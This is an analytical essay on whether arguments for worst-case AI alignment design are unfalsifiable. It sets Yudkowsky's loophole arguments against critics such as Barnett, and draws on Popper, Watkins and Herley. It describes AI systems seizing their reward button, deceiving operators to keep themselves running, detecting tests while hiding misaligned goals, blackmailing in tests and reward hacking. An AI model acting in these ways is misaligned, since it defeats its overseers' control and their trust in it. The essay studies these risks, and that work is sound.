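# Is the case for worst-case AI alignment unfalsifiable? The objection to arguments from unforeseen loopholes, and the replies

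## What is the argument that unforeseen loopholes call for worst-case design?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users want. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about how much a designer may take for granted. Some hold that a very capable system will find ways around its instructions that nobody foresaw, so its design has to be safe whatever those ways are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, made the best-known case for this view in articles on the wiki Arbital and in two fictional dialogues from 2017. Critics reply that no observation could count against the view.

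### The AIXI example

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and its environment sends back an observation (a camera image, say) and a number called the reward. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives the rule for choosing actions in one line. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its history so far, and gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average of total reward from the present cycle to the end of its lifetime.

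That total is AIXI's objective, and the search for the action that makes it largest is optimisation. The full search would take unlimited computing power, so nobody can run AIXI, but scaled-down approximations have learned to play Pac-Man and noughts and crosses from scratch.

The AIXI formula doesn't include what people want, so human wishes have to enter through the reward. Hutter expected them to. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he explained that humans would eventually be the agent's environment and would "want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a button that the programmers press when AIXI does something they like. As long as pleasing the programmers is the only way to get the button pressed, AIXI maximises its reward by pleasing them.

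But AIXI could also take control of the button. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* credits this point to Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's who had spent a summer working with Yudkowsky. Suppose the reward is at most 1 per cycle, the agent runs for a million cycles, and satisfied programmers press the button in one cycle out of ten. Obedience then yields a total reward of 100,000. Suppose also that seizing the button takes 1,000 cycles without reward and yields a reward of 1 in every cycle afterwards, for a total of 999,000. Even if a failed attempt yields nothing, trying to seize the button has the higher expected reward once the chance of success passes about 10 percent. Pressing the button nine times in ten would raise that threshold to about 90 percent but not remove it. The objective therefore favours obedience only until the agent is capable enough to pass the threshold.

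*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument about reward-maximising agents in general. It adds that an agent that foresees the chance to tamper also has a reason to deceive its human operators and keep itself running, because they might notice the tampering and reverse it.

Seizing the button is a loophole, meaning a way for a system to satisfy its objective or its safety checks as written while doing something its designers did not want. An exploit is an actual use of a loophole. AIXI has never run, so it has never exploited anything, and the conclusion that it would seize the button comes from its definition. AIXI is therefore good evidence that a precisely specified and quite natural design can contain a disastrous loophole, but it is not evidence about how often real systems will find their loopholes.

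AIXI is also a weaker example of surprise than Arbital's account suggests, because its inventor, Hutter, had seen at least part of the problem. Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Hutter's 2005 book discussed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it. Hutter's 2012 paper lists the same behaviour among its social questions. In that paper, Hutter also asks whether AIXI would hack its reward system, as a person takes drugs, and answers "likely no", because death would make the long-term reward small. That reason does not apply to a plan that permanently secures the reward channel and keeps the agent alive.

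The history matters because the argument depends on unknown unknowns, meaning failures the designers have not thought of, rather than failures they have listed but cannot quantify. Hutter had listed the manipulation of reward-givers by 2005, so a clearer example is a talk that Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, gave in 2009. Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses, and expected this goal to produce science and art. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky suggested in the question period that the AI would do better to build devices that encrypt long runs of 0s or 1s and then reveal the key. Each time a key was revealed, data that had looked random would compress to almost nothing, and the AI could repeat this without producing any science or art.

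### From missed options to worst-case design

*Unforeseen maximum* describes the general pattern semi-formally. A programmer plans to give a system a goal, *U*, and has a private standard of what is good, *V*. The programmer considers a set of possible policies, finds that the one scoring highest on *U* also does well on *V*, and concludes that a system maximising *U* will be beneficial. But the system searches a larger set. If that set contains a policy that scores higher on *U* but badly on *V*, the system will choose it. According to Yudkowsky, people miss such policies because they look for ways of reaching *U* that they would also like, so the odd, worthless ones do not come to mind.

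The Schmidhuber case gives this only limited support. One expert missed an option, but an audience member found it within minutes. The argument requires that some loopholes escape everyone who looks for them, and a loophole that someone found cannot show that such loopholes exist.

Yudkowsky expects such loopholes because of the power of search. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, the professional imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Suppose that 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make the program misbehave. These are such a small share of the total that trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input may still find one. The professional adds that the searcher need not be hostile,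 as long as something selects for unusual states that chance alone would almost never produce.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when a designer blocks a loophole, the system tends to move to the most similar option still open. Its example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on any list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each penalty works, and the system behaves well for a while afterwards. By the last round it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains directly.

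The story is a thought experiment, and Arbital's main real-world evidence is that firms respond to new laws with practices that barely comply. But the article states three conditions under which the problem should arise. The system must be searching for whatever meets some criterion. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options, unlike noughts and crosses, where a ban on the centre square leaves no near-equivalent. And the designers must have failed to specify exactly what they value. A chess programmer can avoid this failure by defining checkmate.

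These conditions exclude many systems, and readers have questioned how widely the argument applies. A commenter on the Arbital page thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system on the pattern of "maximise this, except for these bad cases", because the pattern looks hopeless from the start. The commenter took the argument as a case against that approach in particular. In a comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a reader argues that the people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write a fairly general patch and to recognise when the model itself needs fixing. Neither objection refutes the logic of the heroin story, but both narrow the range of systems to which it applies.

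If designers overlook options and patching one loophole leads the system to a similar one, then a clean test record is weak evidence of safety. Testers try the failures they can imagine, which are the ones the designers have most likely dealt with already. A system under development may also lack the harmful options it would take later. The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, describes the equivalent in ordinary software. Companies fix every bug they find in normal testing, then ship the product with holes "that only show up under adverse optimization pressure". *AI safety mindset* counts a record of failed attacks as a probabilistic argument for a design, but not as proof.

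Yudkowsky concludes that designers should stop relying on the loophole being absent. His standard illustration is a file of passwords. A programmer with what he calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key, and perhaps encrypt the key too. A programmer with the full security mindset (cryptographer Bruce Schneier's phrase) dislikes having to assume that nobody can read the file. This programmer stores only a scrambled form of each password, called a one-way hash, so that a thief who gets the file still does not have the passwords. The computer can check a password against its hash but cannot turn the hash back into the password.

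Applied to AI, this reasoning leads to worst-case design, which is meant to keep a system safe whatever loopholes exist and however capable the system is, without assuming that any loophole is unlikely or hard to find. Hashing passwords falls short of that standard because it removes only one assumption. The security professional in the dialogue admits that a hash does not make a system absolutely secure, since a user may choose "password" as a password or an attacker may read the password from memory as the user types it.

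### Bridges and ciphers

Yudkowsky compares AI safety with cryptography more than with other kinds of engineering because of the form of the problem. A bridge builder needs to find a design that stays up, while a cryptographer needs to find a design that withstands every attack within an opponent's reach. *AI safety mindset* calls these forms Σ₁ ("there is a design that works") and Σ₂ ("there is a design such that, for all attacks, it holds"), labels from mathematical logic that it says it uses metaphorically. The extra "for all" makes a cipher harder to build and also harder to check, because people can watch a bridge carry traffic but can't observe how a cipher would hold up against attacks nobody has tried.

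The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since a bridge has to survive many kinds of wind and load. But an engineer can design for the frequency of storms because wind does not search for the weakest joint. That method stops working when something is searching for the one condition that would make the structure fail.

Arbital's best example is a program that guards a dangerous action with a password. Its builder has proved mathematically that it answers only "Yep" or "Nope", and has locked the machine in a fortress. A cryptographer then points out that the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A guess that begins correctly therefore takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker can work out the password by timing enough guesses. The proof was sound, but it covered only the program's answers, not their timing. Researchers demonstrated an attack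 of this kind against secure web servers in 2003, and earlier attackers had used timing to discover valid login names on Unix machines.

A cryptographer is justified in presuming that a new cipher is flawed because decades of earlier ciphers have been broken. AI safety has a shorter record. *AI safety mindset* argues that most earlier safety proposals turned out to be incomplete and that the next probably will too. But most of those proposals failed on paper, under criticism from other researchers, and inferring how working systems will behave takes a further step. Arbital also acknowledges that a cipher is assumed to have enemies, whereas an AI becomes an adversary only if something has gone wrong in making it.

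### Two assumptions about what goes wrong

A commenter on *AI safety mindset* objected that the article conflates two very different assumptions. The commenter found it "intuitive and pretty defensible" that a system built to maximise something may maximise it extremely well. But the commenter found it "considerably more speculative" that whenever developers use gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score) to do something impressive, the result may be a malicious superintelligence. The commenter thought the article had not defended this second assumption.

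The difference is in what the system ends up pursuing. AIXI and the happiness machine pursue exactly the reward their designers gave them, and the trouble is that they succeed. On the more speculative assumption, developers train a system for one goal and get an agent that pursues another, which happened to correlate with the first during training. The commenter expected most serious people to accept that this can happen, and perhaps that it typically does, but disputed the analogy between guarding against it and guarding a computer against attackers.

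A reply on the page defends the connection with the example of natural selection, which optimised humans for passing on their genes. Humans came out with no explicit wish to do so, and they need technical training even to understand the criterion. The reply adds that a sufficiently advanced system with a goal of its own might pretend to share its developers' goal. A developer who has found some of the differences between the two goals is then like a programmer who has closed some security holes but has no idea how many remain.

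Evolution shows that selecting hard for one thing can produce minds that want another. But it is a single case, and no designer inspected the results and corrected them along the way, so the commenter's complaint has some merit. The AIXI and heroin examples, which are most of what makes the argument persuasive, support only the milder assumption. Extending the argument to any impressive product of training requires a further premise about what training produces, and that premise needs its own evidence.

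### Three readings of the argument

Yudkowsky's texts move between a universal prediction, an estimate of odds and a piece of advice, sometimes within a few paragraphs.

The universal prediction is the strong claim: every design short of worst-case design will be defeated by some unforeseen loophole once the system is capable enough. With the quantifiers written out, it runs as follows:

Every design short of worst-case design has a loophole that its designers did not foresee, and any system built to that design will use the loophole to defeat it if the system is capable enough.

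In symbols, this has the form ∀D ∈ C, ∃L, ∃k, where C is the class of designs, D is a design, L is a loophole and k is a capability level. The loophole and capability level come after the design in this order, so both can differ between designs, and the claim specifies neither in advance. The security professional in MIRI's first dialogue comes close to this reading when saying that people without the security mindset "always fail at security if the system is at all complex".

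The graded claim restates the same idea as the probability of an unforeseen exploit for a specified kind of design, capability and period. For example, there might be a 30 percent chance of at least one such exploit in the first year that a given kind of agent is in use. The second dialogue applies this reasoning to a fictional company that is building trading drones without much thought for security. The professional puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1 and supposes that good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which is still close to a zero percent chance of success. A project that started with a 15 percent chance could gain far more from the same effort. These figures are illustrative and not based on data, but data could raise or lower estimates of this kind.

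The design rule is to build as if any loophole will be found, which is not a prediction that one will be. In the first dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls talking to someone who doubted that an AI could improve itself very quickly. He told them that the designer's job was not to guess the speed, and that the code should "never hurt you regardless" of the speed. He proposed that the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set limit until a programmer had checked the progress. He applies the same rule in his omnipotence test, which is whether a system would do harm if it could do anything at all. A designer can follow the rule even if they think rapid self-improvement is unlikely. *AI safety mindset* compares this to NASA fixing a fault that would crash a space probe only if seven planets lined up in a row, which nobody at NASA expects to happen during the mission.

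## What does the charge of unfalsifiability say, and who has made it?

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation could show it to be false. Critics say this of the strong claim, that every design short of worst-case design will fail once the system is capable enough. They object to its timing, its wording and the way its proponents handle evidence.

The strong claim has no deadline. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI agent a 1 percent chance of an unforeseen exploit in each month of use, and another gives it 10 percent. The chance of at least one exploit in the first year is 11 percent on the lower estimate and 72 percent on the higher. Over thirty years, the figures are 97 percent and almost 100 percent. Someone who says only that an exploit will come eventually gives us almost no reason to prefer one forecast to the other, and a first year without an exploit would not count against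 their claim.

"Capable enough" has no fixed meaning either. If a system runs for years without an exploit, a proponent can say that it was not yet capable enough. If the only sign that a system is capable enough is that it finds the loophole, the claim is only that systems able to defeat their design can defeat it. A separate measure of capability, such as a score on a named set of programming tasks, would make the claim testable, but someone would have to state the required score before seeing whether the system finds an exploit.

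Critics complain that proponents count only the evidence that supports their case. When testers find a loophole, proponents take it as confirmation. When testers find none, proponents can answer that a loophole exists but hasn't been found yet, that the testers lacked imagination, or that the system behaved well because it detected that it was being watched. Any of these explanations may be true of a particular test. But proponents should not become more confident when a test finds a loophole if they never become less confident when a test finds none.

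Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. "A loophole will defeat this agent by 2030" has a deadline, but a proponent could say in 2031 that the exploit had happened and nobody had noticed. The graded claim includes a period and a level of capability by definition, so only the complaint about evidence can apply to it. The design rule makes no prediction, so none of the complaints applies to it directly.

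### Who has made the charge

Most critics have challenged a broader claim, the prediction that advanced AI will wipe out humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs, premise by premise, the argument of one such critic, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He adds that the prediction is self-contradictory because it assumes an AI able to destroy the world yet so limited that a code bug or blind rule-following makes it go wrong.

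These two accusations are hard to reconcile, since a self-contradictory claim can be refuted by logic alone, without an experiment. The alleged contradiction is also doubtful, because an agent can follow a rule and still be powerful. AIXI, for example, would seize its reward button by following its rule exactly.

Internet of Bugs makes the charge more bluntly in the blog post *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, saying that no experiment or evidence could affect these predictions. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky's latest book calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. This is a much weaker criticism, since an unproven thesis may still be testable.

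The most careful statements come from Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher. In 2024 he commented online on MIRI's communications strategy, which argued for shutting down the development of the most advanced AI. Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 percent and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80 percent, barring a global pause. He therefore objected to their confidence without dismissing the risk. He argued that a model of the world strong enough to support such confidence should almost certainly yield "novel predictions about the state of the world prior to AI doom", which others could use to check it. He said that MIRI's researchers rarely offered any, which made their theories appear unfalsifiable.

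A critic who repeated the charge in 2026 said that minds should have changed when powerful AI turned out to need far too much computing power to emerge from somebody's basement, and when language models picked up human values fairly easily. Seeing no change, the critic inferred that the standard for refuting the argument would always shift. One reader replied that most people worried about extinction think it likely, not inevitable. Another answered that this was a retreat from the claim under attack, since Yudkowsky had predicted that everyone would die. On their book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain that the book's title isn't meant to convey complete certainty, although they consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

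### The cookies and the missing predictions

In that book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours, and that such AIs will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded with the fullest version of the charge, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and its critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

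Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with evidence behind it, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems" and applies only to future superintelligent ones. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make models this capable friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these developments all along.

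Their best-known example concerns a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendliness of today's chatbots. They write that developers trained the chatbots until they talked that way, and that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role. Barnett and colleagues reply that many goals could also lead a coworker to bring homemade cookies to the office, from kindness to a plot to poison everyone. They argue that nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence of it.

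The comparison to a coworker who brings in cookies is only partly fair. People know from experience that coworkers rarely poison each other, and nobody has comparable experience of advanced AI. The coworker also chose to bake. A trained chatbot is closer to an employee who has been rewarded for years for handing out cookies, whose cookies would reveal less about their generosity. But a chatbot's friendly behavior is still some evidence that it is friendly, and the possibility of hidden motives is not evidence that they exist.

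The essay's evidence is also in tension with its charge that the theory is untestable. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. They also examine six kinds of misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as support, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, and conclude that these fit human-like drives better than alien ones. If so, the theory has made predictions about existing systems and done badly on them, so it cannot be untestable.

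The two accusations can be reconciled by separating the theory from its defenders. A theory may suggest certain observations even if its defenders don't accept them as a test. Barnett and colleagues come close to saying this when they leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims or made them too vague to begin with. Habitually reinterpreting claims is a fault in how people argue, and others could still test the theory fairly, but vagueness is a fault in the theory itself.

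### From extinction to loopholes

The strong claim about loopholes is only that a design will fail, which leaves open how much harm will follow. The prediction of extinction also requires that the system gain enough power to kill everyone, that its goals lead it to do so, and that nobody correct it in time. Much of the Mechanize essay is about these extra steps, and a proponent of the loophole claim could concede all of that part.

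The demand for predictions about earlier systems also applies to the argument from unforeseen loopholes. It is harder to evade there because loopholes often turn up in harmless settings, whereas nobody can learn from an extinction after the fact. A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay recalls a simulated bicycle from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). The researchers rewarded the learning program for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, each lap takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer to a distant goal, which is rewarded, and then 40 metres back, which is not penalised.

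The commenter cited the bicycle to argue that MIRI deserves no credit for predicting such behaviour, and is right, since the paper is older than the institute. In a similar case from 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive back and forth along one straight stretch. Everyone in the debate accepts that systems exploit badly written objectives, and Barnett and colleagues themselves list reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the intended task) among the most plausible future risks. More examples like these can't distinguish the strong claim from the ordinary engineering view that objectives contain mistakes and developers fix them.

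The two sides do disagree about whether the fixes will hold. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them. Arbital's heroin story suggests that a patched system will move to a similar loophole. People can observe whether patches hold, but in the heroin story every patch works for a while, so the record so far fits both accounts. Arbital also gives no level of capability at which patching stops working, so the complaint about "capable enough" applies fully to the loophole claim.

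The cookies example is about hidden motives, so it doesn't fit AIXI, which has none. It applies better to the more speculative assumption that training produces an agent with some other goal, which it conceals. Under that assumption, a clean test record is like a plate of good cookies, and a proponent who gives the record no weight should explain why.

### Replies to the essay

A writer who signs as S.K. offered such an explanation in a line-by-line reply. S.K. argued that no existing model could survive without humans or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing, and that the most advanced models probably know when they are being tested. If S.K. is right, we should expect to see no plots, whatever the models' motives.

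The AIXI example already implied this explanation, though it may look like an excuse made up after the fact. AIXI too obeys until seizing the button is likely enough to work. But if present good behaviour reveals little because the models are weak, proponents can't treat all present bad behaviour as a preview of what strong models will do. S.K. cites GPT-4o's fixation on spirals as an alien drive, and also sets aside the lack of plots. Both may be justified, since a model too weak to plot can still show an odd preference. S.K. would still need to say what a model without alien drives would have looked like.

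S.K. also answers the claim that developers can fix problems as they arise, using the fictional forecast *AI-2027*. In it, a leading company improves its AI step by step, but one version becomes misaligned without anyone noticing, because researchers can no longer read its reasoning. A story can't show that this is likely. But *AI-2027* adds that if AIs at that stage still reason mostly in honest, readable English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook would be more optimistic. Barnett and colleagues had asked for this kind of commitment, in which an observation about an intermediate system would change the forecast.

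Other readers objected to the demand for evidence. One commenter on the repost argued that some failures will appear only in very capable systems, and that it is "silly" to answer a logical argument by pointing to missing data. This objection is sound where the premises are secure, as they are for AIXI, but the premise about what training produces is empirical.

### Are endpoints easier to predict than paths?

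Yudkowsky answers the charge by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he can't foresee the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves but expects Kasparov to win. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't guess the turns but knows where the car will end up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this Vingean uncertainty. As a system becomes more capable, observers may grow surer of what it will achieve and less sure of how it will do so. The new book gives the example of a lottery ticket, in a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Nobody knows which numbers will come up, but the buyer will almost certainly lose.

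In his 2024 comment, Barnett called this answer a cop-out that reversed the usual pattern in forecasting. In the long exchange that followed, one participant pointed out that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. Barnett replied that weather is a single outcome, while climate is an average. He said the proper comparison was between the climate of 2040 and that of 2100, and that the climate of 2100 is no easier to predict.

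The participant answered with a projection that the Gulf Stream would collapse before 2095, most likely around 2050. Under that projection, its state in 2100 is nearly certain, but its state in 2040 is not. The example works because an irreversible change is more likely to have happened by a later date, but only because someone had already estimated a range of dates. The strong claim has no such estimate.

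Another example came from chemistry, where the stable end state of a reaction is often easy to predict but the short-lived stages before it are hard even to observe. Barnett accepted this, but said that chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a reaction to settle, and that he had seen no comparable argument that AI must lead to one particular state however people develop it. Even if AI did, someone would still have to show that everybody is dead in that state.

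The participant then asked why Barnett wouldn't accept the chess argument, since the program Stockfish will beat any human with moves no human can predict. Barnett answered that the analogy left too much out. He asked whether humans and AIs are playing a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, whether there are only two sides, whether the AI wants to win, and whether winning means killing everyone or just ending up with more resources.

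These questions weaken the extinction argument more than the loophole argument. Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's victory because he knew what Kasparov was trying to do. The objective of a system like AIXI is also known, so it is reasonable to expect the system to score highly by unforeseen means. But a further argument is needed to show that it will do something its designers did not want in getting that score. A chess program that finds an unforeseen way to checkmate, for example, has done what its programmers hoped.

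A third participant took a middle position, arguing that a true theory about a final outcome need not predict everything that happens before it, but should usually predict some things specific to the theory. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where it will appear in the sky before then, even without knowing its colour. People who forecast that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also predicted a figure for the second month. Climate scientists who make predictions for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070.

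The middle position is the strongest in this exchange, as one of the examples offered against Barnett shows. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay at an unpredictable moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. The prediction that it will decay within the hour is very safe, and it comes from a decay rate that physicists can measure. The same rate implies that about half of a large sample will decay within one minute and three quarters within two. The lottery forecast likewise depends on odds that anyone can check against past draws, and confidence in Stockfish depends on its results in earlier games. In each case, the endpoint is easy to predict because people have tested the underlying regularity elsewhere.

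Some endpoints have weaker support. One commenter noted that Leonardo da Vinci expected human flight centuries before anyone could build an aircraft, because birds fly. Birds were good evidence that flight was possible, but they gave Leonardo no basis for a date or a probability. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he disputed a probability above 80 percent. Another participant warned that a correct theory might not predict the timing, and that its distinctive warning signs might appear only after it was too late to act. This could be true of AI, but outsiders would then have little reason to share the confidence of the theory's author.

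Yudkowsky has himself given credit for predictions about the path of AI development. In late 2021, he and Ngo discussed whether the language model GPT-3 supported a rival view of how AI would develop. Yudkowsky called GPT-3 some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it".

By that standard, the loophole claim needs predictions that can be checked early, as an asteroid forecast can be checked against the asteroid's earlier positions. Arbital's conditions for the heroin story suggest some. Systems that search harder should move to neighbouring loopholes more often after a patch, and this should happen more in open-ended tasks than in closed ones such as noughts and crosses. A proponent who commits to predictions like these, with numbers and named systems, can answer Barnett without relying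 on the endpoint.

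## Is the strong claim impossible to refute?

Barnett complained that MIRI's researchers rarely offered predictions, and they could answer him by offering some. But if the strong claim's logical form means that no observation could contradict it, its proponents could not make it testable even if they cooperated fully.

### Swans, solvents and soul-mates

Failing to find something doesn't refute the claim that it exists somewhere, because the search may have missed it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this point about ravens in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). One white raven would refute "all ravens are black" and prove "there are white ravens". But neither statement mentions a place or a time, so a search that finds no white ravens can't settle either one unless it covers the whole world, past and future.

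Popper gave a more extreme example in *Conjectures and Refutations*. Suppose somebody says that there are Latin couplets that will summon the Devil if recited "in an appropriate manner at a certain time and place". If a recital fails, the couplets, the manner or the time may have been wrong. Popper believed the statement was false but pointed out that no observation could show this. The words "capable enough" make the strong claim hard to refute in the same way that "appropriate" does here, because any failure can be blamed on not meeting the condition.

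The strong claim is that *every* design short of worst-case design has *some* fatal loophole, which makes it more complicated than a claim about one swan or one spell. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins examined statements of this form in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957) and called them all-and-some statements. One of his examples, taken from Carl Hempel, is "every substance is soluble in some solvent". Each substance that dissolves confirms the statement a little, but a substance that fails to dissolve in a thousand liquids does not refute it, since the next liquid may work. Watkins compared such statements to the claim that a house is haunted. Rustling and a moving shape give the claim some support, but a quiet night does not refute it, because ghosts are often invisible.

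The strong claim has the same form, with designs in place of substances and loopholes in place of solvents. Refuting it would take a design that falls short of worst-case design and that no loophole will ever defeat, at any level of capability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that a refutation needs a report of the form "There is an X at Y", which other people can check. Testers can report an exploit in that form, but not the absence of loopholes, because they can check only the loopholes they tried and the systems they had.

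Observation cannot prove the strong claim either, since finding exploits in a thousand designs doesn't show that the next one will fail. Critics who merely reply that some ordinary design will hold forever are making a claim that is just as hard to refute, because someone would have to show that every ordinary design fails, including those nobody has drawn up yet. To make a claim that one exploit could refute, a critic has to name the design.

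Watkins also explained how to make an all-and-some statement testable. "Everybody has a mother" becomes testable if the speaker adds that an umbilical cord once joined each person to her, because a biographer might then find someone who started life in a test tube. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" gives no directions for finding one. Watkins illustrated the difference with a mermaid who lives in some region. If you can search the whole region, you will see her. If you can search only a random tenth of it, your chance is 0.1, and that chance shrinks towards zero if the region grows but the area you can search doesn't. In the same way, a claim that one of a million listed inputs makes a system misbehave is easy to test, and a random 100,000 of them would have a 10 percent chance of including the bad one. The strong claim doesn't list the inputs, so it can't be tested this way.

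None of this makes the strong claim meaningless. As Watkins noted, "every substance has a solvent" contradicts the hypothesis that gold is insoluble, and anyone could refute that hypothesis by dissolving some gold. The strong claim likewise contradicts the statement that a particular ordinary design is safe at every level of capability. Proponents and critics therefore disagree about the world, even if no observation can show that the proponents are wrong. (Whether that counts against the claim is a separate question.)

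Watkins went too far in holding that every all-and-some statement without limits on where to look is irrefutable. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, found a counterexample in economics. In the standard theory of consumer choice, every consumer has some function V that gives higher numbers to the goods they prefer. Suppose that a consumer prefers a to b, finds b at least as good as c, and finds c at least as good as a. No function can satisfy V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a), so these three preferences rule out all of the infinitely many candidates for V.

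The form of the strong claim alone therefore does not make it irrefutable. To refute it, a critic would need a finite set of facts that rules out every loophole in a design, as the three choices rule out every function. For the moves of a noughts-and-crosses program, the critic could get these facts by checking every possible game. For an AI system that acts in the open world, the natural candidate is a mathematical proof of safety, but such a proof depends on assumptions about the world.

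### Herley's proof

The closest thing to a proof of the critics' charge comes from computer security. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research showed that no observation can refute the claim that a defence is necessary. He was criticising the long list of things that experts tell people they must do to be secure.

Herley begins with an object x that protects something, such as the password for a bank account or the software configuration of a computer. Y is the set of every x for which no bad outcome will happen, and its complement, Ȳ, contains every other x. He does not define a bad outcome and assumes only that people recognise one when it occurs.

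A theft from the account shows that its password belongs to Ȳ, but no observation can show that a password belongs to Y, because membership depends on the future as well as the past. Herley calls a set untestable if nobody can ever observe that something belongs to it. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that record does not show that the password belongs to Y.

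He then derives three claims:

1. If someone says that an event will occur but gives no time limit, observation can verify the statement but cannot falsify it. "Somebody will guess this password" remains possible after any number of quiet years.
2. No observation can falsify the claim that a condition is necessary for membership of an untestable set. Let X be the set of things that meet the condition. "X is necessary" means that Y ⊂ X, or in words, that everything safe meets the condition. A counterexample would be something in Y but outside X, and nobody can observe that anything is in Y.
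3. No observation can falsify the claim that a sufficient condition for an untestable set is also necessary. This follows directly from the second claim.

The claim "X is sufficient" reverses the inclusion. It means that X ⊂ Y, so everything that meets the condition is safe. A single break-in at a system that uses the defence refutes the claim, because that system is in both X and Ȳ. People who say that a defence is enough can therefore find out that they are wrong, unlike people who say that nothing less will do.

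Herley's third claim matters because it is easy to go from saying a measure is enough to saying it is necessary. Random passwords of more than 40 characters are presumably enough to stop an attacker from guessing them. Someone might then claim that only such passwords are safe. That is very hard to believe, but no number of years without a break-in while using a 20-character password would refute it.

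### The ratchet

Herley describes the practical effect of this asymmetry as a ratchet. A new attack, observed or only imagined, can justify adding a defence, but no observation can justify removing one. Useless defences therefore pile up unless people never add one by mistake. Nobody can rank the defences either, because each depends on its own untested assumption. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly over which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

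Eventually, it may be impossible to use all the defences together. For example, a separate password for each account is sufficient to stop a breach at one account from affecting the others. If a user with 100 accounts treats this as necessary in every case and gives each account a random 40-bit password, the user has to memorise about 4,525 random bits, with 4,000 for the passwords and about 525 (the base-2 logarithm of 100!) for which password goes with which account. Herley compares this to learning the first 1,362 places of π.

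Each sufficient condition Xᵢ is a subset of Yᵢ, the set of things that are safe against attack i. If the conditions were also necessary, each Xᵢ would contain Yᵢ, so anything safe against every attack would satisfy all the conditions. But if they are only sufficient, the Xᵢ may have no member in common, and people who mistake them for necessary conditions can end up demanding something that does not exist.

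### From passwords to AI designs

The proof carries over to alignment almost line by line, with worst-case design as the measure that proponents call necessary.

| Step | Computer security | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The object x | A password or a software configuration | The design of an AI system |
| The safe set Y | Every x for which no bad outcome will happen | Every design that no unforeseen loophole will defeat, however capable the system is |
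| Evidence that x is outside Y | One break-in | One exploit that defeats the design |
| Evidence that x is inside Y | No observation is enough | No observation is enough |
| The measure X | Everything that uses a given defence | Every worst-case design |
| "X is sufficient" | One break-in despite the defence refutes this | One exploit in a worst-case design refutes this |
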